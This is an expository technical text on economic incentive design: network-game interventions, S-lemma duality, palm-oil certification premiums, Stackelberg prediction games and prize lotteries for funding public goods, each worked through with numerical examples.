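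But lump sums between agents can't create money. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) require that payments to all agents sum to zero and that no agent be worse off than at a baseline, such as the equilibrium without incentives. Because the payments cancel in the sum, the agents' total payoff at the target must be at least their total at the baseline. If it is, lump sums can divide the surplus in any proportions. When the total payoff is concave, this condition is a convex constraint that the planner can include in the target problem.

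For the bus companies, the condition rules out every change because their total payoff is already at its maximum without incentives, when they run (0, 6) and their payoffs are 0 and 18. At (1.5, 4.5), their payoffs before transfers sum to 9, so the planner would have to put in 9 of its own money to leave both as well off as before.

Yan and colleagues also require that, under the incentives, no other actions would make one agent better off without making another worse off. With at least three agents, such payments always exist if each payment may depend on everyone's actions. With two agents, the target must also be a point where the total payoff has zero slope in at least one agent's action. These points lie on two curves, so the set of permitted targets is generally not convex.

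Their baseline is also a weaker test than letting agents refuse one at a time, because a household that opts out of the charging scheme alone does better than it would if there were no scheme.

### Where the method fails

The second step uses only the agents' marginal payoffs at the target. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, show that a planner that doesn't know them can find the supporting prices by trial. But the planner has to be free to use those prices. In the seating problem, the best result depends on which prices it can set:

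| Prices available | Best prices | Trips | Planner's cost, without the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 only | 4.8 | (2.4, 4.8) | 28.8 |
| One price for both | −1 | (0, 5) | 25 |
| One price for each | 3.75 and −0.75 | (1.5, 4.5) | 22.5 |

With fewer prices than agents, or the same price for all, the planner can reach only some combinations of actions, and the target may not be among them. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) shows that a uniform price for a congested facility is efficient if everyone causes the same externality. If externalities differ and demand depends only on price, the best uniform surcharge is their weighted average, with more weight on people whose demand responds more to the price.

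A uniform price can also be harder to compute. *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities* (2011) considers a seller whose customers use a product more when their neighbors in a social network do. If the seller can set individual prices, an explicit formula gives each customer's best price. For a single price, the paper instead gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of customers.

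A cap on a price becomes a constraint on the target. If company 1's subsidy can't exceed 3, any target where that company runs trips must satisfy x₁ + x₂/2 ≤ 3. The best target under this constraint is (0.6, 4.8), at a cost of 23.4, and the supporting prices are 3 and −0.9. The constraint is linear only because the payoffs are quadratic. The planner also has to check targets where company 1 runs no trips, since any low enough subsidy supports them. The best of those is (0, 5), which costs 25.

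If the game fails the uniqueness condition, the supporting prices still make the target an equilibrium, but the agents may settle at a different one. For example, with the heavier congestion cost of 2x₁x₂, the supporting prices for (2, 2) are 6 and 0, and at those prices (6, 0) and (0, 6) are also equilibria. The target is also unstable, because the companies react too strongly to each other. This example contradicts the statement by Maheshwari and colleagues that the equilibrium is unique whenever each agent's cost is strictly convex in its own action.

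A curved rule can solve this problem. If the planner also charges each company (xᵢ − 2)², the matrix in the uniqueness test changes from rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) to rows (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the new matrix passes. The target is then the only equilibrium, and neither company pays the extra charge there. For the same reason, Yan and colleagues add quadratic terms to their incentives to make the target stable when the original game would not.

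## Exact case two: quadratic network games with a single budget constraint

Setting a separate price for each agent leads to a convex problem only if the planner's cost is convex in the actions. If each extra unit of action is worth more to the planner than the one before, the problem stays non-convex. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) gives an exact solution to such a problem when payoffs are quadratic and the planner has a single budget.

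### A game on a network

Each of n agents chooses an action aᵢ and receives

uᵢ = aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − aᵢ²/2.

Here bᵢ is agent i's standalone return, the marginal payoff of its first unit of action when nobody else acts. The number gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between agents i and j, which is the same in both directions. An agent who does more encourages its neighbors to do more if β is positive and discourages them if β is negative. The two bus companies play a game of this form with one link, β = −½, and standalone returns of p and 6, except that they can't run negative numbers of trips, while Galeotti and colleagues let actions take any value.

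The first-order conditions are aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ. In matrix form they are (I − βG)a = b, so the equilibrium response is

a = (I − βG)⁻¹b.

The inverse equals I + βG + β²G² + …, which adds up an incentive's direct effect, its effect through neighbors, then through neighbors' neighbors, and so on. Galeotti and colleagues assume that every eigenvalue of βG is less than 1 in absolute value, so that this sum converges and the equilibrium is unique.

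The planner starts from returns b̂ and adds an incentive pᵢ = bᵢ − b̂ᵢ for each agent, with the budget

p₁² + … + pₙ² ≤ C.

At equilibrium the bracket in agent i's payoff equals aᵢ, so the payoff is aᵢ²/2 and the agents' total payoff is half the sum of the squared actions. Galeotti and colleagues cover any game in which welfare, the total payoff, is w times that sum. If w is negative, the planner wants the squares to be small and the problem is convex. If w is positive, the planner maximizes a bowl-shaped function, which reaches its maximum on the edge of the permitted set and may have several local maxima there.

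### Removing the interactions

Because G is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. Each one is a pattern of incentives across the agents. If the planner changes the returns in proportion to one of these patterns, the equilibrium actions change in the same proportions. Write b_ℓ for the amount of pattern ℓ in b, and λ_ℓ for the pattern's eigenvalue. Then

a_ℓ = b_ℓ/(1 − βλ_ℓ),

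so welfare is w times the sum of α_ℓb_ℓ², where α_ℓ = (1 − βλ_ℓ)⁻² is the pattern's amplification factor. The budget keeps its form, because changing to perpendicular axes doesn't change lengths.

The patterns now affect each other only by competing for the budget. With a multiplier μ on the budget, the first-order condition for pattern ℓ is wα_ℓb_ℓ = μ(b_ℓ − b̂_ℓ), which gives

b_ℓ − b̂_ℓ = b̂_ℓ · wα_ℓ/(μ − wα_ℓ).

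For positive w, the correct μ is larger than wα_ℓ for every pattern and uses up the budget exactly. As μ rises from the largest wα_ℓ, the spending the formula implies falls steadily from infinity to zero, so exactly one μ fits. This reduces a non-convex problem in n variables to one equation in one unknown. The formula works only if b̂ contains some of the most amplified pattern. If b̂ contains none, the planner may still want to add some, and subtracting the same amount is equally good.

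### Two firms

Suppose two firms do research that helps them both, with one link, β = ½, b̂ = (1, 1) and a budget of 2. Let m be the average of the two returns and d half their difference, so b = (m + d, m − d). The interaction doubles the average and shrinks the difference to two thirds, so

welfare = 4m² + (4/9)d², and the budget is 2(m − 1)² + 2d² ≤ 2.

Without an incentive, both firms choose 2 and welfare is 4. The best incentive spends the whole budget on the average, which raises the returns to (2, 2), the actions to (4, 4) and welfare to 16. In the formula, wα is 2 for the average, and the return doubles when 2/(μ − 2) = 1, so μ = 4. At the margin, another unit of budget raises welfare by 4 units.

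The multiplier also proves that no other incentive does better. For every m and d,

4m² + (4/9)d² + 4(2 − 2(m − 1)² − 2d²) = 16 − 4(m − 2)² − (68/9)d².

The bracket that is multiplied by 4 is the unspent budget, which is never negative for an affordable incentive. Welfare is therefore at most 16. This upper bound is the dual value, and here it equals the optimum.

The requirement that μ exceed every wα_ℓ matters when the budget is larger. With a budget of 18, the best returns are (4, 4), with a value of 64. But (−2, −2), with a value of 16, is a local optimum, and a search that only moves uphill can get stuck there. Both points satisfy the first-order conditions, with μ = 8/3 at (4, 4) and μ = 4/3 at (−2, −2). Only 8/3 exceeds 2, the largest wα_ℓ, so the requirement proves global optimality only for (4, 4).

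These totals treat the incentive as a real benefit, such as training that makes research more productive. If the planner instead pays each firm 1 in cash per unit of research, 8 of the 16 is the planner's money, and the total without transfers rises from 4 to 8.

### Which agents to target

When agents encourage each other, Galeotti and colleagues find that the planner should put the most weight on the pattern with the largest eigenvalue. In a connected network, this pattern pushes everyone in the same direction, and hardest on agents whose neighbors are well connected. When agents discourage each other, the planner should put the most weight on the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue. This pattern tends to push neighbors in opposite directions, because if the planner encouraged two neighbors at once, each would crowd out part of the other's response.

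With a small budget, the best incentive also depends heavily on the initial returns. With a large one, the planner can put the whole budget into the most amplified pattern and lose little. For the two firms, if the squares of their initial returns sum to 2, a budget above 6.25 guarantees that the optimum is less than 1% better than this rule. The guarantee requires a much larger budget when two patterns have nearly equal amplification, as in a network of two tight communities with few links between them.

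If the planner knows only the mean of each agent's return, rather than b̂ itself, the fixed incentive that maximizes expected welfare is the one it would choose if the means were the true values. It still has to know the network and β.

### Why one constraint leaves no gap

The proof for the two firms was not a lucky accident of the numbers. It is an instance of the S-lemma, a result from control theory that Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, follow through several branches of mathematics. Derinkuyu and Pınar credit the first proof to Yakubovich in 1971. Take two quadratic functions f and h, neither necessarily convex, where h is positive somewhere. The lemma says that f(x) ≥ 0 at every point where h(x) ≥ 0 if and only if there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that

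f(x) − μh(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

To apply the S-lemma, let f be t minus welfare and let h be the unspent budget, which is positive when the planner offers nothing. Then t is an upper bound on the welfare the planner can achieve exactly when f − μh is nonnegative everywhere for some μ ≥ 0. The smallest such t is the optimal welfare.

A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix M of its coefficients is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv is never negative for any vector v. Finding the smallest t is therefore a convex semidefinite problem. It is the dual of the relaxation that replaces products of variables with new variables, and the S-lemma makes that relaxation exact. Wang and Xia (2014), in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, describe the same result for any quadratic objective with one quadratic inequality. They also describe a newer version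 of the lemma that covers a single equality.

For the two firms, the best possible welfare as a function of the budget C is 4(1 + √(C/2))². This curve is concave, so its tangent at C = 2 never falls below it. The slope of that tangent, 4, is the multiplier. The S-lemma implies that the curve is concave in every problem with one quadratic constraint, even though welfare is convex in the incentives.

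This argument does not use eigenvectors, so the network can be asymmetric. The planner can also subtract its payments from welfare, as long as the objective remains quadratic. The budget can instead limit the total cash payment, p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ. This is a coupling constraint, but the actions are linear in the incentives, so the total payment is a single quadratic function of the incentives. In the two-firm example, a planner that can pay at most 8 in cash again does best by raising the returns to (2, 2).

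### What a second constraint does

Suppose the two firms share a laboratory that can handle only 6 units of research in total. This adds a coupling constraint to the planner's original budget of 2. The best returns are about (2.37, 0.63), which lead to actions of about (3.58, 2.42) and welfare of 9.33. The semidefinite relaxation gives a value of 12.

The relaxation overshoots because it requires the limits to hold only on average. In effect, it lets the planner set returns of (2, 2) with probability ¾ and (0, 0) with probability ¼. Each choice costs 2. The firms do 8 units of research under the first and none under the second, so the averages are 6 units of research and a welfare of 12. A real planner can't use this lottery, because the laboratory would be overloaded three times out of four. When the budget is the only limit, a lottery gains nothing, because welfare rises more and more slowly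 as the budget grows.

*Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) proves that the semidefinite relaxation remains exact when linear inequalities are added, provided a condition on dimensions holds. Roughly, enough independent patterns must share the largest amplification for the planner to move among them without affecting the added constraints. The two-firm example has only one such pattern, and Galeotti and colleagues rule out such ties by assuming that no two eigenvalues are equal.

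Even requiring actions to be nonnegative may make the formula's solution suboptimal. If the two firms are rivals, with β = −½, the formula's best returns are about (2.12, 0.13), at which firm 2 chooses −1.23 and welfare is 4.5. If firm 2 can't choose a negative action, it chooses zero at these returns and welfare falls to 2.24. The planner would do better to spend the whole budget on firm 1, which gives 2.91. Galeotti and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise for small enough budgets if the initial actions are positive. Here the limit is about 0.31.

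The form of the budget also matters. If the planner limits the sum of the incentives' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares, the set of allowed incentives has 2n corners, each of which spends the whole budget on one agent. The objective is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and the planner can find the best one by checking them all. If each agent has a separate cap instead, there are 2ⁿ corners, which is too many to check in a large network.

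Galeotti and colleagues justify the squared cost with an example in which each agent is a population of people who choose yes or no. Those closest to indifferent are the cheapest to sway, and each further person costs more, so the total cost grows with the square of the change. This assumes the planner knows how reluctant each person is and can pay each one a different amount.

### Palm oil in Indonesia

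Parasnis and Amin (2024), in *Optimal Interventions in Coupled-Activity Network Games*, see no natural reason to limit the sum of squared interventions in their problem, so they cap each agent's intervention separately. Their agents manage oil palm plantations and divide their effort between certified production and production that clears protected forest. Effort in one activity makes the other more costly, at a rate β between 0 and 1. Neighboring plantations help each other, with strength δ within the same activity and a weaker strength κ across activities. The planner raises the price of certified oil for each agent, up to that agent's cap, to maximize the agents' total payoff while keeping total effort in forest-clearing production below a tolerance.

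The total payoff is again convex in the prices, and there are now 2n + 1 linear constraints. Parasnis and Amin note that such problems are NP-hard in general.

A plantation without neighbors shows where the bowl comes from. In this example, β is 0.2 and the prices are 0.3 for certified oil and 1 for uncertified oil. The plantation puts 0.10 units of effort into certified production and 0.98 into uncertified production, and earns 0.51. If the planner swaps the two prices, the plantation still earns 0.51, but its effort in uncertified production falls to 0.10. If the planner instead sets both prices to 0.65, halfway between the original and swapped prices, the plantation splits its effort evenly between two activities that interfere with each other. It then earns only 0.35, the lowest earnings between those two price settings.

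Raising the certified price can also increase forest clearing. More certified production discourages an agent's own clearing but encourages clearing by neighbors. Parasnis and Amin prove that the first effect is larger on every network if κ is less than βδ. Above that level, higher certified prices increase unsustainable effort on some networks.

Requiring one price for each connected region makes the problem tractable. Plantations in different regions don't interact, so welfare is a sum of one term per region. Each term is bowl-shaped in that region's price, and only the tolerance for unsustainable effort links the regions. The relaxation replaces each term with the straight line between its values at the lowest and highest permitted prices, which is never below the original curve. The planner first sets each region's price at whichever of these two extremes gives more welfare. If unsustainable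 effort is still too high, the planner raises prices region by region, starting where this loses the least welfare per unit of effort removed, until it meets the tolerance.

At most one region, the last one, ends up with a price strictly between its limits. Parasnis and Amin's Theorem 8 states that if there is no such region, the relaxation is exact. Otherwise, it gives an upper bound on welfare. The theorem assumes that

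- network effects are weak enough for a single equilibrium, and κ is less than βδ;
- every agent does some of both activities before the planner intervenes, and no cap is high enough to end an agent's unsustainable effort;
- setting every price at its cap meets the tolerance, and no region's welfare is the same at both ends of its price range.

If the last region's price falls between its limits, the planner can lower the tolerance until that price reaches its cap. The relaxation is then exact for the new problem, which is a restriction of the original one. Suppose that raising the last region's price by r, between 0 and 1, changes welfare by r² − 1.2r and removes r units of unsustainable effort. If the planner needs to remove at least 0.5 units, the best choice is already r = 1, with a loss of 0.2, so the stricter tolerance doesn't increase the loss. If it needs to remove only 0.1, the best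 choice is r = 0.1, and the stricter tolerance raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.2. Parasnis and Amin acknowledge that welfare may fall. In the second case, the original relaxation shows that the loss is at least 0.02 under the original tolerance, so the planner knows that the stricter one adds at most 0.18.

For their Indonesian data, Parasnis and Amin start from maps showing 1,846 plantation concessions in 255 connected regions. They use 10 of these regions, containing 191 concessions, which cover about 3.07 million hectares, a fifth of the country's oil palm land. Uncertified oil sold for $1,056 a tonne in 2022. Premiums for certified oil were between 0.2% and 5.2%, and certification cost between $5 and $35 a tonne, so after paying for certification, a producer received between 0.97 and 1.05 times the uncertified price.

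At these prices, the planner's best policy is to set every certified price at its cap. With the same average cap, individual caps give considerably more welfare than regional prices and reduce unsustainable effort by about the same amount. Fining unsustainable production and paying out the fines as premiums reduces unsustainable effort much more, but raises welfare less if the planner adds no money. Fines and premiums together achieve a similar welfare gain with 65% of the budget that the individual premiums need.

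The main palm-oil results are therefore weak evidence for the relaxation, since the answer was a corner solution that the planner could have found without it. The effect sizes also depend on values of β, δ and κ (0.2, 0.1 and 0.01) that Parasnis and Amin chose for illustration rather than estimated from plantations' behavior.

### Predicting people who want a different prediction

The S-lemma also solves a machine learning problem, the Stackelberg prediction game, in which the planner offers no reward. A learner announces a formula for predicting labels from data, and the people who supply the data then alter it. Wang, Chen and colleagues give spam filtering and fraud detection as applications in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021).

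Suppose a record has one feature, x = 2, and a true label of 1. The learner predicts wx. The supplier wants a prediction of 0 and changes x to x̂ to minimize (wx̂)² + (x̂ − 2)², where the second term penalizes tampering. The prediction is then 2w/(1 + w²). A learner that ignores the tampering picks w = 0.5 and predicts 0.8. A learner that anticipates it picks w = 1. The supplier then lowers x to 1, and the learner correctly predicts 1.

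With many records and features, each prediction is a ratio, and the learner's squared error isn't convex in w. Wang and colleagues add a variable α, equal to the squared length of w divided by the weight on the cost of tampering. The error is then a ratio of two quadratic functions, subject to a single quadratic equality that defines α. To test whether the error can fall below a given level, they multiply through by the denominator, which leaves a problem to which the equality version of the S-lemma applies. They then find the best level and its multiplier by solving one semidefinite problem, whereas an earlier exact method had to solve about 30 of similar size. Reducing that problem to a simpler convex one made their method up to 20,000 times faster than the earlier method.

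*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) removes the ratio with a change of variables that turns the problem into least squares on a sphere. In the one-record example, the new variables are 2w/(1 + w²), which is the prediction, and (w² − 1)/(w² + 1). Their squares sum to 1.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, build a fast solver for the sphere version. They argue that its answers are globally optimal because there is no duality gap and the solver converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions. But on a sphere, those conditions don't guarantee a global optimum. In the one-record example, w = −1 also satisfies them, even though its prediction of −1 is the worst possible. As with the two firms, the learner also has to check that the multiplier is large enough to prove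 the bound.

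## A prize lottery that pays for a public good, and why it falls short

The planner in the third exact case has far fewer tools. A charity can't tax anyone, and it seldom knows enough to offer each donor a different price. But it can sell tickets for a prize and spend the money left over on its cause. Morgan (2000) analyzes this game in *Financing Public Goods by Means of Lotteries*, and Kim and Zhu build their convex program on it. The incentive is a single number, the size of the prize, which the planner announces in advance.

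### Giving without a prize

A public good benefits everyone, whoever paid for it. Suppose two shops share a dark street. If G is the amount spent on street lighting, in thousands of dollars, each shop gains

hᵢ(G) = 2 ln(1 + G).

The first thousand is worth 1.39 to each shop and the second only 0.81, so the benefit is concave.

Another dollar of lighting is worth buying as long as the shops' marginal benefits add up to more than a dollar. At the optimal amount G* they add up to exactly one dollar, which economists call the Samuelson condition. Here the condition is 4/(1 + G*) = 1, so G* = 3, and the total payoff is 4 ln 4 − 3, or about 2.545.

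If the shops donate, each stops when its own marginal benefit is 1, so 2/(1 + G) = 1, which gives G = 1 and a total payoff of 1.773. A further dollar would benefit each shop by a dollar, but the shop that paid it would only break even. Leaving others to pay for a shared benefit is called free riding. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analyzed this donation game in 1986. The best-known result of that analysis, according to Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020) in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, is that moving income between donors doesn't change the total they give, as long as the same people keep donating.

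Sometimes nobody gives at all. If each shop's benefit were 0.75 ln(1 + G), initial spending on lighting would return only 75 cents per dollar to each shop, so neither would contribute. The shops' combined return would be $1.50 per dollar, and the optimal amount of lighting would be 0.5.

### The lottery as a game

The charity announces a prize R and each agent i spends sᵢ on tickets. Total sales are s̄, so agent i wins with probability sᵢ/s̄. The public good receives G = s̄ − R. If sales don't cover the prize, the charity cancels the lottery and returns the money. Agent i's expected payoff is therefore

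uᵢ = R·sᵢ/s̄ + hᵢ(s̄ − R) − sᵢ if s̄ ≥ R, and 0 otherwise.

The formula also applies to a charity that divides the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner. The two schemes are equivalent because Morgan assumes that agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected winnings.

An extra dollar of tickets raises the agent's share of the prize and adds a dollar to the public good. For an agent who buys tickets, the first-order condition is

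R(s̄ − sᵢ)/s̄² + hᵢ′(G) = 1.

If all n agents buy tickets, we can add up their conditions and substitute R + G for s̄, which gives

h₁′(G) + … + hₙ′(G) = 1 + (n − 1)·G/(R + G).

Without a prize, the right side is n, as with donations. As R grows, it falls toward 1, the value that the Samuelson condition requires. For the two shops, the equation becomes

2G² + (R − 2)G − 3R = 0.

*Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, to measure how much is lost when agents act selfishly. Kim and Zhu divide the optimal total payoff by the total payoff at equilibrium, so a ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost.

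| Prize R | Tickets per shop | Lighting G | Total payoff | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (donations) | – | 1 | 1.7726 | 1.436 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 1.89 | 2.3535 | 1.081 |
| 30 | 16.35 | 2.70 | 2.5330 | 1.005 |
| 300 | 151.48 | 2.96 | 2.5450 | 1.0001 |
| Social optimum | – | 3 | 2.5452 | 1 |

These ratios depend on where we set the zero point for payoffs. If each shop's payoff also included 200 of its own wealth, the price of anarchy for donations would drop from 1.436 to 1.002, although the shops would lose as much as before.

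### Why a prize raises more than it costs

The charity can still gain from offering a prize even though it pays for the prize out of sales. With a prize of 3, the last dollar that shop 1 spends earns it 31 cents in expected winnings and 69 cents in better lighting. Shop 2 gets the same 69 cents in lighting but loses 31 cents in expected winnings, because the two shares of the prize add up to one. So shop 1 ignores a net benefit of 39 cents to its neighbor, whereas a donor would ignore a full dollar. With a prize of 30 it ignores 8 cents, and with a prize of 300 about 1 cent.

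The prize has to be fixed in advance. If the charity promised to pay out half of sales, each ticket would still reduce the other shop's chance of winning but would also enlarge the prize. Morgan shows that these effects cancel. The shops would spend 2 and get 1 back in prizes, leaving 1 for lighting, the same amount that donations would fund. A flat rebate of 50 cents per dollar, paid from the contributions themselves, fails for the same reason. Fifty cents is the supporting price at G*, but it works only if the money comes from elsewhere, such as a tax.

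Once there is a lottery, nobody donates directly, because a dollar spent on a ticket funds as much lighting as a donated dollar and also gives the buyer a chance of winning.

Morgan's Theorem 1 states that the lottery provides more of the public good than donations do. This is true when at least two agents buy tickets, as the lemma behind the theorem requires, but a small prize may attract only one. Suppose shop 1's benefit is 3 ln(1 + G) and shop 2's is ln(1 + G), so that G* is still 3. With donations, shop 1 gives 2 and shop 2 gives nothing. With a prize of 3, only shop 1 buys tickets. It spends 5, is certain to win back 3, and so again funds 2. Shop 2 buys tickets only when the prize is above 4, and the lighting improves as the prize rises past that level.

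Even a small prize can fund some of the public good when nobody would donate without the lottery. When G is close to zero, the right side of the summed condition is close to 1 whatever the prize, so the lottery funds some of the good if and only if the first dollar spent on it is socially worthwhile. With benefits of 0.75 ln(1 + G), a prize of 3 gives G = 0.36, compared with the optimal 0.5.

The cancellation rule creates a second equilibrium in this case, in which nobody buys tickets. If the other shop buys none, a shop that buys 3 worth just wins its money back, and buying more would cost it more than the extra lighting is worth. Morgan removes this equilibrium by assuming that the charity can cover a tiny shortfall. If the charity runs the lottery even when sales are a dollar short of the prize, a lone buyer can pay a dollar less than the prize and be sure of winning it. Kim and Zhu omit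 this assumption but still state that the equilibrium is unique, which is false in this example. The two shops with benefits of 2 ln(1 + G) don't have the problem, because either would fund 1 of lighting on its own.

### Why no finite prize is enough

At the social optimum, the marginal benefits sum to 1. The summed condition allows this only if G/(R + G) is zero, which requires an infinite prize or no public good. Franke and Leininger (2013) also explain the contradiction in *On the Efficient Provision of Public Goods by Means of Lotteries*, where they show that if the equilibrium provided G*, ticket sales would have to equal the prize, leaving no money for the public good.

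The incentive to buy another ticket depends on how large the prize is compared with total sales. It is strong enough only when the prize takes up all the sales, but the public good needs some of that money. Raising the prize makes the public good's part a smaller fraction of sales without ever making it zero. For the two shops, the prize needed to reach a given G is

R = 2G(G − 1)/(3 − G),

which grows without limit as G approaches 3. The planner's problem therefore has no solution, because a larger prize is always slightly better.

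The remaining loss is small in this example, but to fund about 2,960 dollars of lighting, each shop has to spend more than 151,000 dollars on tickets for an even chance of winning 300,000. Morgan assumes that the agents are rich enough to do this. If each shop had only 20,000 dollars to spend, the best prize would be about 37,300 dollars, which would fund about 2,740 dollars of lighting. With a larger prize, both shops would still spend everything they had, so each extra dollar of prize money would come out of the lighting.

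Larger groups need larger prizes, because the shortfall term in the summed condition is multiplied by n − 1. Suppose 100 shops share the same total benefit, so each gains 0.04 ln(1 + G). A prize of 30 then funds only 0.51 of lighting, compared with 2.70 for two shops. Reaching 2.70 would take a prize of more than 3,200.

A gift from an outside sponsor can increase the lighting when there is a lottery. Without one, donors would respond to a gift of 0.5 by giving 0.5 less themselves, and the lighting would stay at 1. In the lottery with a prize of 3, the same gift raises the lighting from 1.89 to 2.00 if it goes to the lighting fund, and to 2.06 if it is added to the prize. Morgan proves that adding a small gift to the prize is always better than adding it to the fund. But the shops reach G* only if the sponsor pays for all the lighting, because only then can all the ticket money go to the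 prize.

The planner can also change the odds. Morgan considers lotteries in which the chance of winning is proportional to sᵢ raised to a power α, which favors big spenders when α is above 1. With α = 2 and a prize of 3, each shop spends 3 and the lottery funds exactly 3 of lighting. The planner has to match the power to the prize, because with α = 2 any larger prize would fund too much lighting.

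Franke and Leininger instead count some agents' tickets more than others'. They prove that with two agents, this can't reach G* if the agents are identical, like the shops, but can with a finite prize if their marginal benefits differ at G*. For example, if the benefits are 2√G and √G, a prize of 18 is enough when the second agent's tickets count double. Kim and Zhu subtract a set amount from each agent's spending before calculating the shares, which works for identical agents too.

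"Bigger is better" also depends on the agents being risk-neutral. Jindapon and Yang (2020), in *Free riders and the optimal prize in public‐good funding lotteries*, study agents who dislike risk. If too few of them are willing to gamble, there may be no equilibrium that funds anything. Agents who are more risk-averse buy fewer tickets, and some free ride even though they value the public good more than those who pay do. When the agents are identical, one finite prize maximizes the public good, and the amount provided is always more than optimal. Dividing the prize in proportion to spending would remove the gamble, so this objection applies more to the raffle than to Kim and Zhu's formula.

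### Bounding the loss without finding the equilibrium

When agents differ, computing the equilibrium means working out who buys tickets. Kim and Zhu bound the price of anarchy without doing so. Let H(G) be the sum of all the agents' marginal benefits. At any equilibrium in which the lottery takes place, whoever buys,

H(G) ≤ 1 + (n − 1)·G/(R + G).

The planner doesn't know G, but it does know that G lies between 0 and G*. Kim and Zhu put G* in the numerator and 0 in the denominator, which can only make the right side larger:

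H(G) ≤ 1 + (n − 1)·G*/R.

Since H falls as G rises, this sets a minimum for G, and therefore a maximum for the price of anarchy. With two shops and a prize of 30, G must be at least 2.64 and the price of anarchy at most 1.007 (its true value is 1.005). With a prize of 3, the bound guarantees only G ≥ 1, which the shops would reach by donating.

The planner can tighten the bound by using G* in both places, because the fraction G/(R + G) rises with G. The guarantee for a prize of 3 then improves to G ≥ 1.67, and the maximum price of anarchy drops from 1.436 to 1.128.

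Kim and Zhu also give a bound in the other direction. For an ordinary lottery, their printed formula shows only that G is at most G*, but their proof contains a sharper bound. For a prize of 30, the sharper bound is G ≤ 2.704, so the price of anarchy is at least 1.0045.

With these bounds, a planner can choose a prize knowing only the number of agents and the sum of their marginal benefits. To guarantee a price of anarchy of at most 1.01 for the two shops, a planner using Kim and Zhu's upper bound would set a prize of about 25, although about 19 would be enough. For the 100 shops, the bound requires a prize of about 2,450 and gives no guarantee at a prize of 30.

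## The corrected lottery: a convex program that loses nothing, and its limits

An ordinary prize lottery would fund the right amount of a public good only if ticket sales equaled the prize, which would leave no money for the good. In Kim and Zhu's lottery, the planner announces a prize R and an offset cᵢ for each agent, then subtracts the offset from that agent's spending before dividing the prize. The remaining spending can then equal the prize while total sales exceed it by the cost of the public good.

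### What the offsets do

Let s̄ be total sales and c̄ the sum of the offsets. Agent i spends sᵢ and expects a payoff of

Uᵢ = R(sᵢ − cᵢ)/(s̄ − c̄) + hᵢ(s̄ − R) − sᵢ if s̄ ≥ R, and 0 otherwise.

The shares of the prize still add up to one. An agent that spends less than its offset usually has a negative share, and Kim and Zhu have it pay that amount to the planner as a fine.

An offset works like an entry fee. The agent first pays cᵢ, which buys no chance of winning, and then spends the rest on tickets that count. For example, the two shops each gain 2 ln(1 + G) from G thousand dollars of street lighting, and the best amount is G* = 3. If each shop has an offset of 1.5 and the prize is 4, each spends 3.5, of which 2 buys tickets that count. The two fees pay for the 3 of lighting, and the counted tickets pay for the prize. Without offsets, the same prize would fund only 2 of lighting.

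At this point, another dollar from shop 1 gives shop 2 lighting worth 50 cents and lowers shop 2's expected winnings by 50 cents. Shop 1 ignores both effects, but they cancel, so its marginal payoff equals the two shops' combined marginal payoff. In the ordinary lottery, the money for the lighting also counts as tickets, which makes the total ticket count larger than the prize. An extra ticket therefore takes less from the other shop than the extra lighting gives it.

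### From two levels to a convex program

The planner's first goal is the highest total payoff that its constraints g(s, R) ≤ 0 allow, where each function in g is convex in the agents' spending and the prize. Among the incentives that achieve this payoff, it wants the smallest R + αc̄, where α ≥ 0 is a weight on the offsets. Kim and Zhu assume that at least one permitted choice of prize and offsets leads to G*, so the planner can ignore every incentive that leads to any amount other than G*.

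The proof starts from the first-order condition. Write T for the counted tickets, s̄ − c̄, which is the same as R + G − c̄. For an agent that spends something, the condition is

R(T − (sᵢ − cᵢ))/T² + hᵢ′(G) = 1.

If all n agents spend something, adding their conditions gives

h₁′(G) + … + hₙ′(G) = 1 + (n − 1)(G − c̄)/T.

At G* the left side is 1, so c̄ must equal G*. Conversely, suppose c̄ = G* and T is positive. If G were above G*, the left side would be below 1 and the right side above 1, and the reverse would hold if G were below G*. The two sides can therefore be equal only at G*. So the lighting is optimal exactly when the offsets add up to its cost.

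We also have to rule out idle agents, meaning those that spend nothing. For an idle agent, the left side of the first-order condition is at most 1. Suppose the agents provide G* while one of them is idle. Adding all n conditions gives c̄ ≤ G*. Adding only the conditions of the agents who spend then shows that their marginal benefits sum to at least 1. But all n marginal benefits sum to exactly 1 at G*, and the idle agent's is positive, so those of the agents who spend must sum to less than 1, a contradiction. The same two sums prove the converse when some agents might be idle.

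Once c̄ = G*, the number of counted tickets T equals R, and the first-order condition simplifies to

sᵢ = cᵢ + R·hᵢ′(G*).

The planner can compute hᵢ′(G*) in advance. Each agent's spending is therefore affine in the prize and the offsets, meaning that it is a constant plus fixed multiples of them. A convex function of affine expressions is still convex, so the planner can solve the convex program

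choose R > 0 and c ≥ 0 to minimize R + αG*
subject to c̄ = G*
and g(c₁ + R·h₁′(G*), …, cₙ + R·hₙ′(G*), R) ≤ 0.

Every incentive that leads to G* already satisfies c̄ = G*, so requiring this equality excludes none of them. The two problems therefore have the same feasible set and the same optimal value, as Kim and Zhu's Theorem 5.1 states. The weight α has no effect on the choice, because the sum of the offsets is the same for every feasible incentive.

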